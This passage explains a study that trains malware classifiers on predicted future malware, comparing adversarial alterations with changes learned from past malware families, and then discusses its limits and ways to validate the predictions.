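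They made the predictions in two ways. The first was the usual form of adversarial training, in which they altered known malware so that it fooled the current classifier. The second was to learn from past changes. They trained a neural network to alter a family's samples from one period until a second network couldn't distinguish them from the family's samples from the next period. They then applied the learned changes to the newest malware, including changes from one family to other families, because malware authors copy each other.

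The researchers compared each addition against a classifier retrained on all the latest real data, which is harder to beat than one left without updates. As an upper limit, they also trained a classifier on real malware from the test period, as if they had predicted it perfectly. The table shows how much each addition raised or lowered the share of malware caught, in percentage points, with the classifiers set to flag about 1% of harmless files.

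| Added to the training data | Public Ember data, 2018, tested monthly | Avast data, 2019, tested weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Malware altered to fool the classifier | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Malware predicted from past changes | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Real malware from the test period | +5.9 | +7.0 |

Past changes gave about a fifth of the possible gain on one dataset and nearly half on the other. In the best week the gain was 13 points. Altering malware to fool the classifier did not help on average, perhaps because the people who wrote the real malware had never faced this classifier and had no reason to evade it. Adversarial training might predict better if a company repeated the test with the classifier its customers use.

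Even the gains from past changes are probably larger than a company would see. This test covered only the 21 malware families that changed most in each dataset, and the researchers chose them partly using test data that a company wouldn't have had yet. On all the malware in the Avast data, a classifier retrained every week already caught over 95%, and adding real malware from the following week improved it only slightly. A company that can retrain weekly may therefore have little to gain from prediction.

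The study also measures detection, not whether the predicted samples resembled later malware. Training on more varied malware might simply have made the classifier more tolerant of change. To check the predictions, a company could store its invented attacks with their dates, wait a year, and count how many of them real attackers had used. It would need to compare the result with a simple forecast, such as one that assumes next year's attacks will look like this year's. No published study seems to have done this for attacks in real use.

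Such a count would have the same problem as the hit count of an old rule. If the company trains its defence on the predicted attacks, attackers may be deterred from using them, and correct predictions would then look wrong. The company could leave some predicted attacks out of training to see whether they appear, but that would expose its users to the attacks it most expects.
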